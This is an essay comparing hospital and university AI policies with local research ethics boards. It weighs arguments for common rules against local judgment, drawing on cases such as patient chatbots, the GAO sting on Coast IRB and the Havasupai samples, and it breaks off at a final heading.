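# Locally customized AI principles and inconsistent protection of users

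## Institutional AI principles and the ethics-board precedent

Hospitals, universities, newsrooms and public agencies increasingly write their own AI principles, which are rules for how staff may use AI and how the institution must treat the people it uses AI to serve. Some also build these rules into the systems they offer. The underlying model often comes from an outside provider, the company that trains the model and sets the outer limits on its use. The deploying institution then offers the model to its own users under its own instructions. Two institutions can therefore run the same model but give the same person different protections, meaning the safeguards the person actually receives, such as consent, disclosure, human review, privacy or referral to help. Research ethics is the closest long-running precedent, because separate local boards have for decades reviewed the same medical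 study at many hospitals.

In a hypothetical case, two hospitals in one city, Eastgate and St Brendan's, offer patients the same chatbot. A woman who sees a heart specialist at Eastgate and a knee surgeon at St Brendan's asks both chatbots whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. At Eastgate, a nurse reads the answer before it goes out and adds a question about the woman's kidneys, and the message is labelled at the top as drafted by software. At St Brendan's, the answer appears in four seconds under the hospital's logo, with no indication that nobody has read it.

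The case combines practices that already exist. The Miami Herald reported in April 2026 that Sutter Health in California and Reid Health, which serves Indiana and Ohio, had introduced Emmie, a patient chatbot from the records company Epic. *That message from your doctor?*, published in The New York Times in 2024, had already reported that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using an AI feature in MyChart, Epic's patient portal, to draft replies to patients. Officials at several of those systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients about it.

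### Three ways to customize AI

An institution can write a policy, set up a committee that approves uses of AI, change a model's behavior through instructions or further training, or do all three.

A written policy takes the least effort of these and reaches furthest, since one document can cover every use on the premises, but it works only through the people who read it. A committee reviews proposed uses one at a time and attaches conditions. UC San Diego Health began using AI to draft replies to patients in spring 2023, and *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale, 2025) describes how its AI governance committee chose to tell patients about the practice. According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, members debated whether a notice was necessary, given that doctors already use other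 documentation shortcuts and that a mention of AI might worry patients. Such decisions are often made near the top of the organization. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (2025) surveyed US research health institutions, and 22 of 36 respondents described a centralized process for adopting generative AI.

Instructions are text that the institution's technical staff give the model before it receives the patient's or doctor's words, while training changes the model itself. Small changes to either can alter what people do. In a study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, clinicians started from the AI draft in 19.4 percent of the cases where they saw one. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* notes that this share rose modestly as the system's prompting improved. Arnett reported in April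 2026 that some health systems have built their own internal chatbots. This gives them more room to shape how the chatbots behave.

A rule set at one of these levels may not be carried through to the next. Eastgate promises openness about AI in its policy, its committee approved the chatbot on condition that a nurse reads medical answers, and its engineers wrote the notice into the chatbot's instructions. St Brendan's may have the same sentence about openness in its policy, but the woman with the tablets doesn't benefit from it if nobody there turned it into a condition or an instruction.

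### What an ethics board decides

An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that must approve most research on people in the United States before it starts. In the UK and much of Europe, the equivalent is a research ethics committee (REC). American boards follow the Common Rule, a federal regulation that covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. The current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist, and someone with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes, or reject it.

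The chair or an experienced member can approve a study without a full meeting if it poses no more than "minimal risk" and belongs to a category on a government list, but only the full board can reject it. "Minimal risk" means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The board also decides what researchers must tell people when seeking consent, in what language, and whether to grant a waiver, which lets researchers skip a protection the rule would otherwise require. When it reviews recruitment, the board checks that the selection of subjects is "equitable" and that people open to pressure, such as prisoners or children, have additional safeguards.

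The regulation leaves much to each board's judgment. Risks must be "reasonable" in relation to benefits, and privacy provisions must be "adequate". A board may also require researchers to tell subjects more than the rule lists if it thinks this would meaningfully protect them. Suppose researchers want to test the chatbot on patients at both Eastgate and St Brendan's. The two boards could reach different decisions without either misreading the regulation. Eastgate's board might regard bad advice about drugs as more than minimal risk and insist on the nurse, while St Brendan's might compare the chatbot to a leaflet in the waiting room and let one member approve the study.

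Multi-site studies, which are run at several institutions under one protocol, provide useful evidence of how review boards differ. Ordinarily, nobody can tell whether a board with many objections is strict or has received riskier studies. When twenty boards review the same protocol, any differences in their decisions must come from the boards or the places they serve. Such boards have often disagreed. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required single IRB review, in which one board acts for every site, for most of the multi-site research it covers within the United States. Exceptions remain where another law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or where a federal agency finds a single board unsuitable.

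### Belmont's principles and their AI descendants

The reasoning behind the boards' checklist comes from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the federal health department, HHS, still publishes. The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to; the duty to seek informed consent follows from it. Beneficence means avoiding harm, increasing possible benefits and reducing possible harms, so boards weigh risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who enjoys the results. The commissioners had in mind a period when research subjects were mostly poor patients on hospital wards, while private patients received most of the improved care. They wrote that they did not expect the principles to settle every hard case.

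In 2025 a working group at EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, used the Belmont Report as the starting point for its *AI Ethical Guidelines*. The guidelines keep beneficence and justice, change respect for persons to "respect for autonomy", and add transparency, accountability, privacy, nondiscrimination, and the assessment of risks and benefits.

The AI principles keep Belmont's terms more faithfully than their content. Belmont's respect for persons also requires protecting people with diminished autonomy, which the working group's definition of autonomy omits. Belmont treats justice as a matter of distribution, while the working group treats it chiefly as the inclusion of all voices in an AI system's design, although it also asks for equal access for students of every income. A technology unit at the University of Delaware also cites Belmont for beneficence, which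 it glosses as "Do no harm" and connects with the university's own value of academic freedom. The three documents therefore attach somewhat different duties to the word "beneficence".

The working group tells institutions that they may adopt the principles "either entirely or partially", or adapt them to their own contexts. It recommends oversight committees, clear consent, opt-outs, and a way for students who object to AI to complete courses without it. But in a worked scenario on AI-assisted grading, the group leaves open whether students should have a right to opt out, and whether faculty, students or the institution should decide. Two universities could therefore cite the same guidelines even if only one of them grants that right.

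### Responsive and arbitrary differences

Not every difference in protection wrongs someone. The Belmont Report starts from the principle that equals ought to be treated equally, but accepts that age, competence, deprivation and several other distinctions sometimes justify treating people differently. By the same reasoning, a difference in protection is responsive if a relevant difference between places or people explains it, and arbitrary otherwise.

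If the chatbot at St Brendan's answered only questions about parking and visiting hours, omitting the nurse's review would be responsive, because a wrong answer would do the patient little harm. It would also be responsive for Eastgate to send its notice in four languages if many of its patients read no English. Staffing is harder to judge. St Brendan's may have no nurse free at night, and staff are part of what research boards call local context, the facts about a site that bear on review. A shortage might justify slower answers, or a chatbot that declines medical questions after ten o'clock. It would not explain why the hospital fails to tell patients that the review is missing, which would take only a line of text.

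Two Californian university hospitals closely resemble the invented pair. UC San Diego Health tells patients when a doctor has used an AI draft. Stanford Health Care officials told the Times that their system did not, according to MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*. Both used the Epic tool, and both are subject to the same state law. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages but exempts any message that a licensed provider has reviewed. San Diego's stated reason for telling patients, that AI-assisted replies may stand out from a doctor's usual style, would apply equally at Stanford. Stanford may have had a reason for its practice, and the practice may have changed since 2024, but on the public facts the difference looks arbitrary.

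*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), a survey of 1,455 patients at Duke University's health system, reports no large loss of satisfaction when patients learned that AI was involved. MHAOnline adds that more than 75 percent remained satisfied. This weakens the argument that a hospital should withhold the information to protect patients' feelings. About 81 percent of respondents held degrees, so a hospital with a very different population could still argue that its patients would react worse, but it would need to show that they do. Pointing out that other hospitals also don't tell patients would not help much. The Belmont commissioners refused to base how much research subjects are told on what local practitioners commonly disclose, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet, as was also the case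 with AI drafts in 2023.

Some people assert that local differences exist without naming one. In interviews for *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (2011), an administrator defended local review of American studies by imagining what might go wrong in Timbuktu. This example gives good reason to think that some communities differ, but little reason to think that two American hospitals do. Still, *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) describes a dilemma in eliminating arbitrary differences: fixed rules guarantee consistency but exclude morally relevant facts, while discretion admits those facts but produces inconsistent decisions. The paper favors discretion, with safeguards.

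Institutions can differ in paperwork without differing in protection. San Diego's notice tells the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named doctor reviewed and edited it. Duke's shorter notice says the doctor wrote the message "with the support of automated tools", which arguably gives the doctor too much credit. Patients still learn from either notice that software helped produce the message and which doctor is responsible for it, and that is most of the notice's purpose. A longer notice doesn't necessarily protect patients better, since Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* observes that patients rarely read or understand long consent forms.

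Institutions with identical paperwork can also protect users unequally. At Eastgate, the protection from human review depends on how carefully the nurse checks the drafts. In an April 2024 study described by MHAOnline, 7 percent of 156 AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm if sent unedited. The content of doctors' replies also changed when they used AI, which suggests that some were adopting the model's assessment. Newer models may make fewer errors, but reviewers who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

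### Limits of the comparison

The clearest gap between research and everyday AI use is in consent. Under the Common Rule, researchers must normally ask for consent, and people who refuse lose nothing to which they were otherwise entitled. The rule covers only systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge, so it does not require a hospital to ask for consent when it uses a chatbot simply to answer patients. In everyday use, often nobody asks. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) reports that clinicians rarely tell patients when AI contributes materially to an ultrasound finding, and that consent practices vary by institution. For AI note-taking, practices also vary between individual clinicians, and *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025) cites work in which many clinicians were unsure what consent they needed.

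Whether this silence is wrong is still an open question. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, point out that doctors do not usually discuss older decision aids, such as software that reads heart tracings, and ask whether AI calls for anything different. The case for telling patients seems stronger for chatbots, which may bypass clinicians, as The Hastings Center warns in a briefing. Patients also have less freedom to leave than research volunteers. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets, for example, can decline a study far more easily than she can change cardiologists. Bioethics Today describes the consent that clinics collect at the front door as a contract that patients must accept or go without care there.

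An IRB's task is also narrower because it reviews one protocol at a time, with a stated procedure and group of subjects. An AI policy may have to cover grading, admissions, advising and course materials, as the EDUCAUSE principles do. Whether two policies share the same wording does not establish whether they lead to the same treatment of a given patient or student, so comparing documents gives weaker evidence than comparing twenty decisions on one protocol. Cases like the MyChart drafts, where many institutions decide about a single tool, most closely resemble a multi-site study.

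Ethics boards also share a binding regulation, which AI committees mostly lack. *Mapping AI regulation in health care* (2026) counted health-AI policies as of January 1, 2026, and found more than a hundred issuing bodies and more advisory instruments than binding clinical rules. *Making shiny objects illuminating* notes that recommendations from industry consortia such as the Coalition for Health AI are not mandatory. In many health systems, according to *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), key decisions about validation, safety and oversight fall to the individual organization. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) calls the governance of AI in American hospitals "fragmented and reactive". If boards that apply one regulation to one protocol can disagree, committees with no common regulation might disagree more. However, shared products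 tend to reduce differences between hospitals, because hundreds of them buy the same product from the same vendor, and patients get the vendor's default where a hospital changes nothing.

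## The case for common rules

Hospitals that buy the same chatbot could run it under the same rules. A higher body, perhaps a regulator or a legislature, would decide which protections patients get, and Eastgate and St Brendan's would both have to provide them. People who favor common rules in research ethics rarely call local boards useless. The editorial in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Ethical Overkill* (2014) grants that an institution's own review expresses responsibility to its community, lets it adapt a study to local needs and guards it against lawsuits, but continues, "Sadly, evidence suggests that much of this effort is misplaced."

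Four arguments support the position, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

### Like protection for people in like situations

The equal-treatment argument starts from what institutions owe to individuals:

1. Institutions owe like protection to people in like situations.
2. People at different institutions are often in like situations.
3. When each institution makes its own rules, such people often get unlike protection.
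4. Institutions should therefore follow common rules wherever the people they serve are in like situations.

Shamoo and Schwartz (2008) support the first premise in *Universal and Uniform Protections of Human Subjects in Research* by appealing to a broad consensus that all human beings have equal moral worth. Local boards usually resist the second premise. When the law professor Christopher Robertson moved to the University of Arizona, the rules there treated telling research subjects how much they would earn as "undue influence", although boards had allowed Robertson to do it for years. In *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, Robertson asks, "Are human subjects in Idaho more susceptible to risks than those in Arizona?"

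*Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (Getz, 2011) describes twelve boards that reviewed the same general brochure about clinical trials. All twelve suggested changes, but only one rejected the brochure, because it considered the word "hope" coercive. Getz chaired the nonprofit that produced the brochure and was plainly annoyed. Still, it is hard to think of any fact about that board's patients that would make "hope" coercive only for them.

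Commercial reviewers present the argument as a matter of quality control. *Are the Criteria for Approval Sufficient to Protect Research Participants* (2022), published on the website of the review company WCG, holds that decisions should not depend on who sits on the board, at which meeting the board considers a study, or where the study falls on the agenda. WCG has a commercial interest in this kind of consistency, but no one argues that people's protection should depend on the order of an agenda.

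Common wording alone would not be enough. American boards already share a federal regulation, and Robertson's complaint is that it is too unspecific to stop them from making many policies of their own. Robertson proposes a default rule that a board may leave only by deliberate decision, much as American states adopt model rules for lawyers with slight changes. That would shift the burden of proof to the institution that wants to differ. It would also go some way to answer *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, where the defense of discretion draws on a comparison with criminal sentencing. (Whether communities may also differ because they hold different values is a separate dispute.)

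In the chatbot case, the second premise holds about as firmly as it could, because the patient at Eastgate and the patient at St Brendan's are the same woman, with the same vulnerable kidneys. However, the argument concerns only equality, so Eastgate could satisfy it by dismissing its nurse and leaving the woman equally unprotected at both hospitals, which philosophers call levelling down. Anyone who wants the nurse at both hospitals needs a further argument about how much protection patients should have.

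### Many reviewers and diluted responsibility

It seems natural to think that a study is safer if twenty boards have looked at it. In 2010 Jerry Menikoff, who directed the federal Office for Human Research Protections, argued the opposite in *The Paradoxical Problem with Multiple-IRB Review*. Two separate mechanisms support the claim, and the argument is clearest with both spelled out:

1. When many boards review one protocol, each can rely on the others to catch a serious flaw.
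2. A board that does catch one usually cannot change the protocol. It can only keep its own site out of the study.
3. A flaw may therefore survive twenty reviews more easily than one review by a board that has sole responsibility and the power to insist on changes.

The first premise is diffusion of responsibility, a term Check uses in *Literature Review* to summarize Menikoff's article. The second, reported by Getz, is that a worried board withdraws or the sponsor drops the board, and the study goes ahead elsewhere unchanged. In Menikoff's words, the result may be "less-than-optimal protection" for volunteers.

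This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is limited. Check also summarizes a Parkinson's disease trial in which 37 sites used their own review boards. The boards made about five changes per site to the consent form but no substantive changes to the protocol. Menikoff would predict this result, but we would also expect it if the protocol was sound to begin with.

Menikoff's argument supports a common reviewer more than common rules, since the boards were already applying the same regulation. The argument is one reason the United States requires single IRB review. *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule* (Dove, 2019) examines that requirement in light of British experience.

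Similar mechanisms can operate when hundreds of hospitals buy one AI product. Eastgate's committee may assume that the vendor has tested the model on patients with kidney disease, while the vendor may assume that hospital staff will catch bad answers. If Eastgate finds that the model handles kidney disease badly, it can decline to buy it, but that doesn't fix the model St Brendan's uses. However, a hospital has more control over its chatbot than a local board has over a shared protocol, because it can assign a nurse, add a notice or block a whole class of questions. There is therefore a strong argument for common testing of the underlying model, but a much weaker one for common rules about how hospitals deploy it.

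### Choosing the most lenient reviewer

In the United States and Canada, a company that runs clinical trials can often choose which board reviews them. Spellecy and May (2012) note that American boards differ in how they apply the regulations, how long they take and what they decide, so the choice matters. The argument from reviewer shopping combines these facts with a claim about money:

1. Some reviewers are more lenient than others.
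2. The company under review chooses its reviewer, and delay costs it money.
3. The reviewer earns its living from being chosen.
4. Risky studies will therefore tend to reach lenient reviewers, and strict reviewers will have a reason to relax.

The third premise comes from Lemmens and Freedman (2000), *Ethics Review for Sale*, who compare commercial review boards to administrative courts and tribunals and apply the legal rules on bias to the boards. Administrative law has always judged financial conflicts of interest severely, and they argue that the structure of private review tends to breach one of that law's core principles. The objection therefore doesn't require proof that any particular board member was swayed. In a later debate, *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot, 2006), the critics add that such proof is rarely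 possible, and that companies facing a strict board "can simply go to the one next door".

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this. Its staff invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a product to help women heal after surgery, as Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. The protocol called for pouring a full liter of the product into the patient's abdomen. GAO modeled the study on a real product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn after deaths and infections, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). GAO sent the protocol to three independent review boards.

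Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved the protocol by seven votes to none and described the product in its minutes as "probably very safe". Coast accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the agency's public database would have exposed it. It never asked for the animal studies mentioned in the protocol, and mainly requested a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. The chair relied on a colleague's recommendation and voted without reading the whole protocol.

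The second board asked for the animal results. Its manager feared that the product could cause infection or sepsis, and an employee called the protocol "junk". The third board asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". According to that member, the board voted unanimously to reject it. GAO withdrew the study from both boards before any further review because it could not answer their questions. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's credentials.

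The test was small, and GAO had picked boards with light paperwork, so one approval in three can't be used to estimate how often boards approve such studies. *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), in Applied Clinical Trials, records the complaint by Coast's chief executive that the fraud was unlike anything an actual client had attempted. But once Congress asked about the study, Coast's own staff needed only hours to establish that it was a sham. *IRB Found Coasting Through*, also in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that the FDA sent a warning letter, and *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* describes Coast as closing because of the test.

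The test proves that a lenient board was available, but not that real companies look for one. The best evidence on that question comes from another part of the investigation, in which GAO invented a review board and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery, and its research coordinator said the company chose the board for its low price and quick turnaround. The contrary evidence is FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), in which the agency dropped a plan to make researchers disclose earlier reviews. Most of the 55 comments it received came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping, and the agency concluded that the practice was absent or too minor to need a rule. This is weak evidence, because the government's own inspectors had described cases in which the second board did not know about the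 first, so it would have had nothing to report.

The case complicates the argument for centralizing review, because all three boards, including the one that failed, were independent of the institutions doing the research. Penn Medicine warned in a news release that for-profit boards may face added commercial pressure, especially under private equity owners. Ezekiel Emanuel, on the other side of the 2006 debate, replied that hospital boards have conflicts too, since members judge their colleagues' work and the hospital wants the money and prestige that trials bring. He added that nobody had data showing for-profit boards to be worse. Yet Emanuel favored regional review organizations, and the critics praised the Swiss authorities in Basel, who gave each board exclusive jurisdiction after a scandal there. Either arrangement would stop companies from choosing their reviewer, which a central board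 that competes for fees would not do.

Patients seldom choose which AI principles protect them, because hardly anyone picks a hospital by its AI policy. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) worries that organizations that make or use AI can mix and match ethical principles until they find a set they like. It then becomes hard to tell whether two organizations follow the same standards. Floridi recommends clear, shared and publicly accepted standards, and cites as an example a set of European guidelines from an expert group that included Floridi. Floridi also concedes that much of the diversity among published principles is in their wording.

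Vendors more closely resemble the trial sponsors. A company with a doubtful chatbot can sell first to St Brendan's, where the committee asks few questions, and then show other hospitals that a respectable customer already uses it. This danger is more plausible than documented. It also differs from the research case, where Coast's approval would have let the invented company start testing on people whatever the other two boards thought. A sale to St Brendan's affects patients at Eastgate only if Eastgate treats the sale as a substitute for its own review.

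### Unequal expertise

A rule about AI is only as good as its writers' grasp of what the system can do, and hospitals differ greatly in the staff they can put on the job. The argument from expertise is short:

1. Writing good rules for AI takes people who understand it.
2. Small and poor institutions have few such people.
3. Their rules will tend to be worse, and the people they serve will be less well protected through no choice of their own.
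4. A central group of experts should therefore write the rules for everyone.

Research boards have long had this problem. IFP, a think tank, describes early academic review as dependent on unpaid faculty volunteers. Report on Research Compliance (2024) shows the problem recurring with AI. When someone asked about small boards, which rarely see complex protocols, a speaker named Comeau replied that Massachusetts General Hospital was in "a very unique situation" because it had access to a lot of AI expertise. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what members of an AI review board should understand, including machine learning, language processing and computer vision. A rural hospital with a small technology department is unlikely to find five people with that knowledge. The article criticizes companies' internal ethics boards because they "introduce even more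 inconsistency". It proposes an industry-wide model for AI review boards, although each organization would still have its own board.

This argument applies to AI almost as well, but it doesn't by itself justify making common rules compulsory. A hospital that cannot write a good rule can copy one, and Comeau's answer to the small boards was that Massachusetts General was working with Harvard, MIT and others on open-source tools. To justify compulsion, supporters would also need to show, for example, that institutions without experts can't tell good rules from bad ones, or that some would ignore a good rule because it costs money. Both seem likely to be true of some hospitals. Experienced boards can also be careless, as Coast was despite having approved drug trials for major manufacturers.

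### A uniform rule can be uniformly weak

The main reply to all four arguments is that everyone may end up with the same bad rule. In GAO's investigation, HHS's national registration system for review boards accepted a board GAO had invented, whose president was a three-legged dog called Trooper. HHS also approved the paperwork that would let GAO's invented device company apply for federal research money. At the hearing, Representative Greg Walden read out names that had raised no suspicion, including Phake Medical Devices and the town of Chetesville, Arizona. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month. HHS officials told GAO that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, partly because they expected the later funding process to expose any fraud. Menikoff's diffusion of responsibility can therefore also occur within a single national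 system.

Local variation can limit the damage from a mistake like Coast's. Suppose the device had been real and three hospitals had each used a different one of the three boards. Patients at two of the hospitals would have been safe, but none would have been if Coast had reviewed for all three. Menikoff replies that the company would drop the two strict hospitals and recruit more women at the third, so nearly as many people might be exposed. That is a good answer for clinical trials, which can move to wherever approval is easiest, but it works less well for hospital chatbots. If Eastgate turns a chatbot down, its patients do not become St Brendan's patients, so Eastgate's caution protects them. Local variation is therefore better protection against mistakes in AI than it was in research.

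Defenders of common rules can still argue that one weak rule is easier to find and fix than a hundred, and that the fix reaches everyone at once. This holds only if someone is looking for weaknesses. GAO reported in 2023 that HHS oversaw about 2,300 institutional review boards in the United States and inspected few of them. One HHS agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the department had not determined how many inspections it needed.

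## The case for local judgment

People can defend local judgment without defending boards like Coast. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin, who argued in the journal *Bioethics* in 2004 for letting ethics committees differ, concede that committees should try to remove differences caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest. They reject only the goal of complete consistency. They offer arguments from justice, moral pluralism and due process, and admit that these do not settle how much variation is acceptable, or on which questions.

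Committees disagree, and *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* calls this ethically concerning because it may lead to unequal treatment of participants. A defense of local judgment therefore has to be justifiable to the person who gets less protection, as well as to the committee that wants to keep its freedom.

### Different places, different risks

According to the justice argument, two committees can reach different decisions without treating either group of patients unjustly, because they serve different populations. Griffen Allen gives an example in Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*. If a study risks leaving people unable to exercise hard, a board whose patients are mostly active-duty soldiers may consider that a more serious harm than a board whose patients are mostly elderly.

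This is a good example of a responsive difference, but it doesn't show who should write the rule. A national rule could require every board to weigh a side effect by how much it would harm the people in the study, and the two boards would still reach different decisions. Such a rule might work better than a local habit of generalizing about "the elderly", since some eighty-year-olds are fit enough to swim every morning.

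The argument that local differences justify local rules also assumes that people at a distance won't know which local facts matter. That is sometimes true, but in the case of the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, Eastgate's staff probably know nothing about ibuprofen and kidneys that a national committee would not.

### More than one reasonable answer

The pluralism argument starts from the claim that committees have no access to a single moral truth for checking their decisions. Volunteers' safety and the benefit to future patients are different kinds of value, with no common scale for weighing them. Two careful committees can therefore rank them differently without either making a mistake.

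The research ethics committee in Harrow, in London, considered a study that carried a very small risk of death for healthy volunteers. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, allowed such a study only if the importance of its objective outweighed the risk, but offered no way to measure importance. The committee rejected the study, though not unanimously. Some members mainly wanted to prevent harm, some wanted to let informed adults take part in useful research, and some were torn. A committee with slightly different members might have approved it.

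*A stamp of approval is not a seal of ethics*, an editorial from November 2025, argues instead that a trial cannot be ethical in one jurisdiction but not another. It holds that committees' approvals may differ because they largely check whether a study conforms to local law and custom, but that the ethics of the trial depends on principles that apply everywhere. A pluralist can accept those principles and still expect people to disagree about how to apply them. People who agree that needless suffering is wrong may still disagree about whether a dentist causes it by taking an extra sample of gum for research. The editorial is persuasive about clear cases, but Harrow's case was not clear.

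Even if pluralism explains why committees differ, it may not justify the difference to someone who is worse off because of it. Suppose the woman asks St Brendan's why no nurse reads the answers she receives, and the hospital replies that reasonable people disagree about human review. That explains why the two hospitals chose differently, but it gives her no reason to accept the choice that leaves her less safe. A better reply would be that a reviewed answer takes a day, that patients with urgent questions are safer with a quick one, and that the committee gave more weight to speed. She may still disagree, but she can now ask whether patients with urgent questions are in fact safer with quick answers.

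A second difficulty is that if values differ between committees, they also differ between the patients of one hospital, and it's unclear why the committee's ranking should override the woman's own. Consent partly solves this problem in research, because a volunteer can decline a study the committee has approved. A hospital that took pluralism seriously might let each patient choose between a quick answer and a reviewed one. Pluralism also doesn't favor the hospital's committee over a legislature, which can choose between reasonable views too.

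### A fair hearing and an independent reviewer

Two juries can hear similar evidence and reach different verdicts without wronging either defendant, as long as both trials were fair. Under the due process argument, the same is true of committees. How a committee reaches its decision matters morally, as well as what it decides, so different outcomes don't prove that anyone was treated unfairly.

Only committees that deliberate can use this defense. Coast's chair, who voted without reading the whole protocol, could not use it, and neither could St Brendan's if nobody there ever discussed labelling its messages. Research committees also hear mostly from researchers, who can answer their questions. Patients rarely attend, so the members from outside the institution have to represent them. A hospital's AI committee would also need someone to represent patients.

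Imposing consistency from above may also take away committees' independence. An advisory group once recommended that Britain's Department of Health use training to reduce "excessive inconsistency" among research ethics committees. Training in ethical theory would not remove the disagreement, because people who share a theory still apply it differently. To remove it, the training would have to tell committees what to conclude. A health department has an interest in promoting research, as do universities and sponsors, and together they form a much stronger lobby than research volunteers. If the department supplied the answers, committees could no longer independently check that lobby.

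That is a serious worry about research, but AI committees are less well placed to raise it. A hospital's committee may be independent of the state, but it usually answers to the hospital that is buying the chatbot.

English law respects a decision-maker's independence within limits. Under the "Wednesbury" principle, named after a 1947 case, a court intervenes if a public body considered something irrelevant, ignored something relevant, or decided something so absurd that no reasonable body could have done so. It does not intervene merely because it would have decided differently. By this standard, an ethics committee could not let a researcher's fame sway it or overlook a real risk of serious injury, but otherwise it could reach its own view.

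Coast's approval would fail the test, since the board never asked for the animal studies. The test is less useful if committees judge what is reasonable by what other committees do, because a bad practice would become acceptable as soon as a second hospital adopted it.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot see

Allen argues that the main problem is secrecy, more than variation itself. Boards do not readily publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell well-founded differences from careless ones, and both will seem arbitrary. Allen suggests that boards routinely review one another's decisions and open them to public comment. One could go further and bar boards from demanding anything of researchers that they can't justify in public, which would probably have ruled out the objection to the word "hope" in a brochure.

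Of all these arguments, Allen's is the easiest for an institution to act on. A sponsor may have good reason to keep parts of a protocol confidential, but a hospital's reasons for leaving a label off a message contain little that is commercially secret. Publishing reasons would let the woman, or Eastgate's committee, notice if St Brendan's had none, though it would not make the reasons good. Allen accepts that some boards may understate risks for money and that others misunderstand the regulations, and wants every board to meet a threshold of competence and integrity.

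### The Havasupai blood samples

The strongest case for local knowledge comes from the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing in their community, and Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that the researchers collected blood and medical records from about 400 members between 1990 and 1994. The members signed a broad consent form that allowed study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but they believed the research would concern only diabetes.

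The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. Work on the samples continued without the tribe's knowledge and covered mental health, alcoholism, and the tribe's migration and origins. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 at a dissertation presentation. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*) and to return more than 100 DNA samples (Couzin-Frankel, 2010, *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*). The settlement also included funds for a clinic and a school, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*.

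The signed forms make the case useful here, because a distant reviewer who checked only their wording might have found nothing wrong. But research on a tribe's origins can contradict the tribe's own account of where it came from, and findings about alcoholism can stigmatize members who never gave blood. Reviewers trained on the Belmont Report might miss both harms. *Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing* cites criticism that the report lacks a community focus, and *Awareness of Family Caregiver Resources and Alignment with Traditional Culture* observes that academic boards try to protect individuals but often fail to protect tribes' interests.

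Many tribes now review research themselves. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* describes how the Havasupai issued a moratorium on biomedical research in their territory and the Navajo Nation set up its own review board and made researchers submit to its civil courts. The tribal board described in *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* reviews all research on people within its band's jurisdiction, whatever other boards have decided. It follows the band's Seven Grandfather Teachings as well as the Belmont Report. The band can also refuse to allow publication of findings it considers harmful. University boards do not normally have this power, and it could keep useful results from other people.

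This history supports tribal review much better than it supports hospitals or universities that write their own AI principles. Arizona State is in the same state as the Havasupai, but that did not prevent the harm. Tribal boards also give control to the people who bear the risk, and they have political authority. *A framework for enhancing ethical genomic research with Indigenous communities* explains that the US government recognizes tribes as "domestic-dependent nations", and many tribes have their own laws and research codes. A hospital may know its patients well, but they didn't elect its AI committee and usually can't remove it.

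A community can keep control of ethics review even when a study has only one reviewer. *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People* describes a trial for which the Cherokee Nation's own board served as the single institutional review board. Experts disagree about whether to exempt studies of unique ethnic or religious groups from single review. Eight of the 20 panelists in *Local context review by single institutional review boards* favored an exemption.

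Local control can also create the inconsistency that worries its critics. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* points out that it is unclear who should approve research when the data come from Native people off tribal lands. A Havasupai woman might have her tribe's protection at home and lose it at a clinic in Phoenix, though she has the same reasons for wanting it in both places. Many of the workshop's 36 participants might say that her tribe should review the Phoenix research too, since solidarity emerged at the workshop as a reason for tribal review wherever research takes place.

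### Shared error

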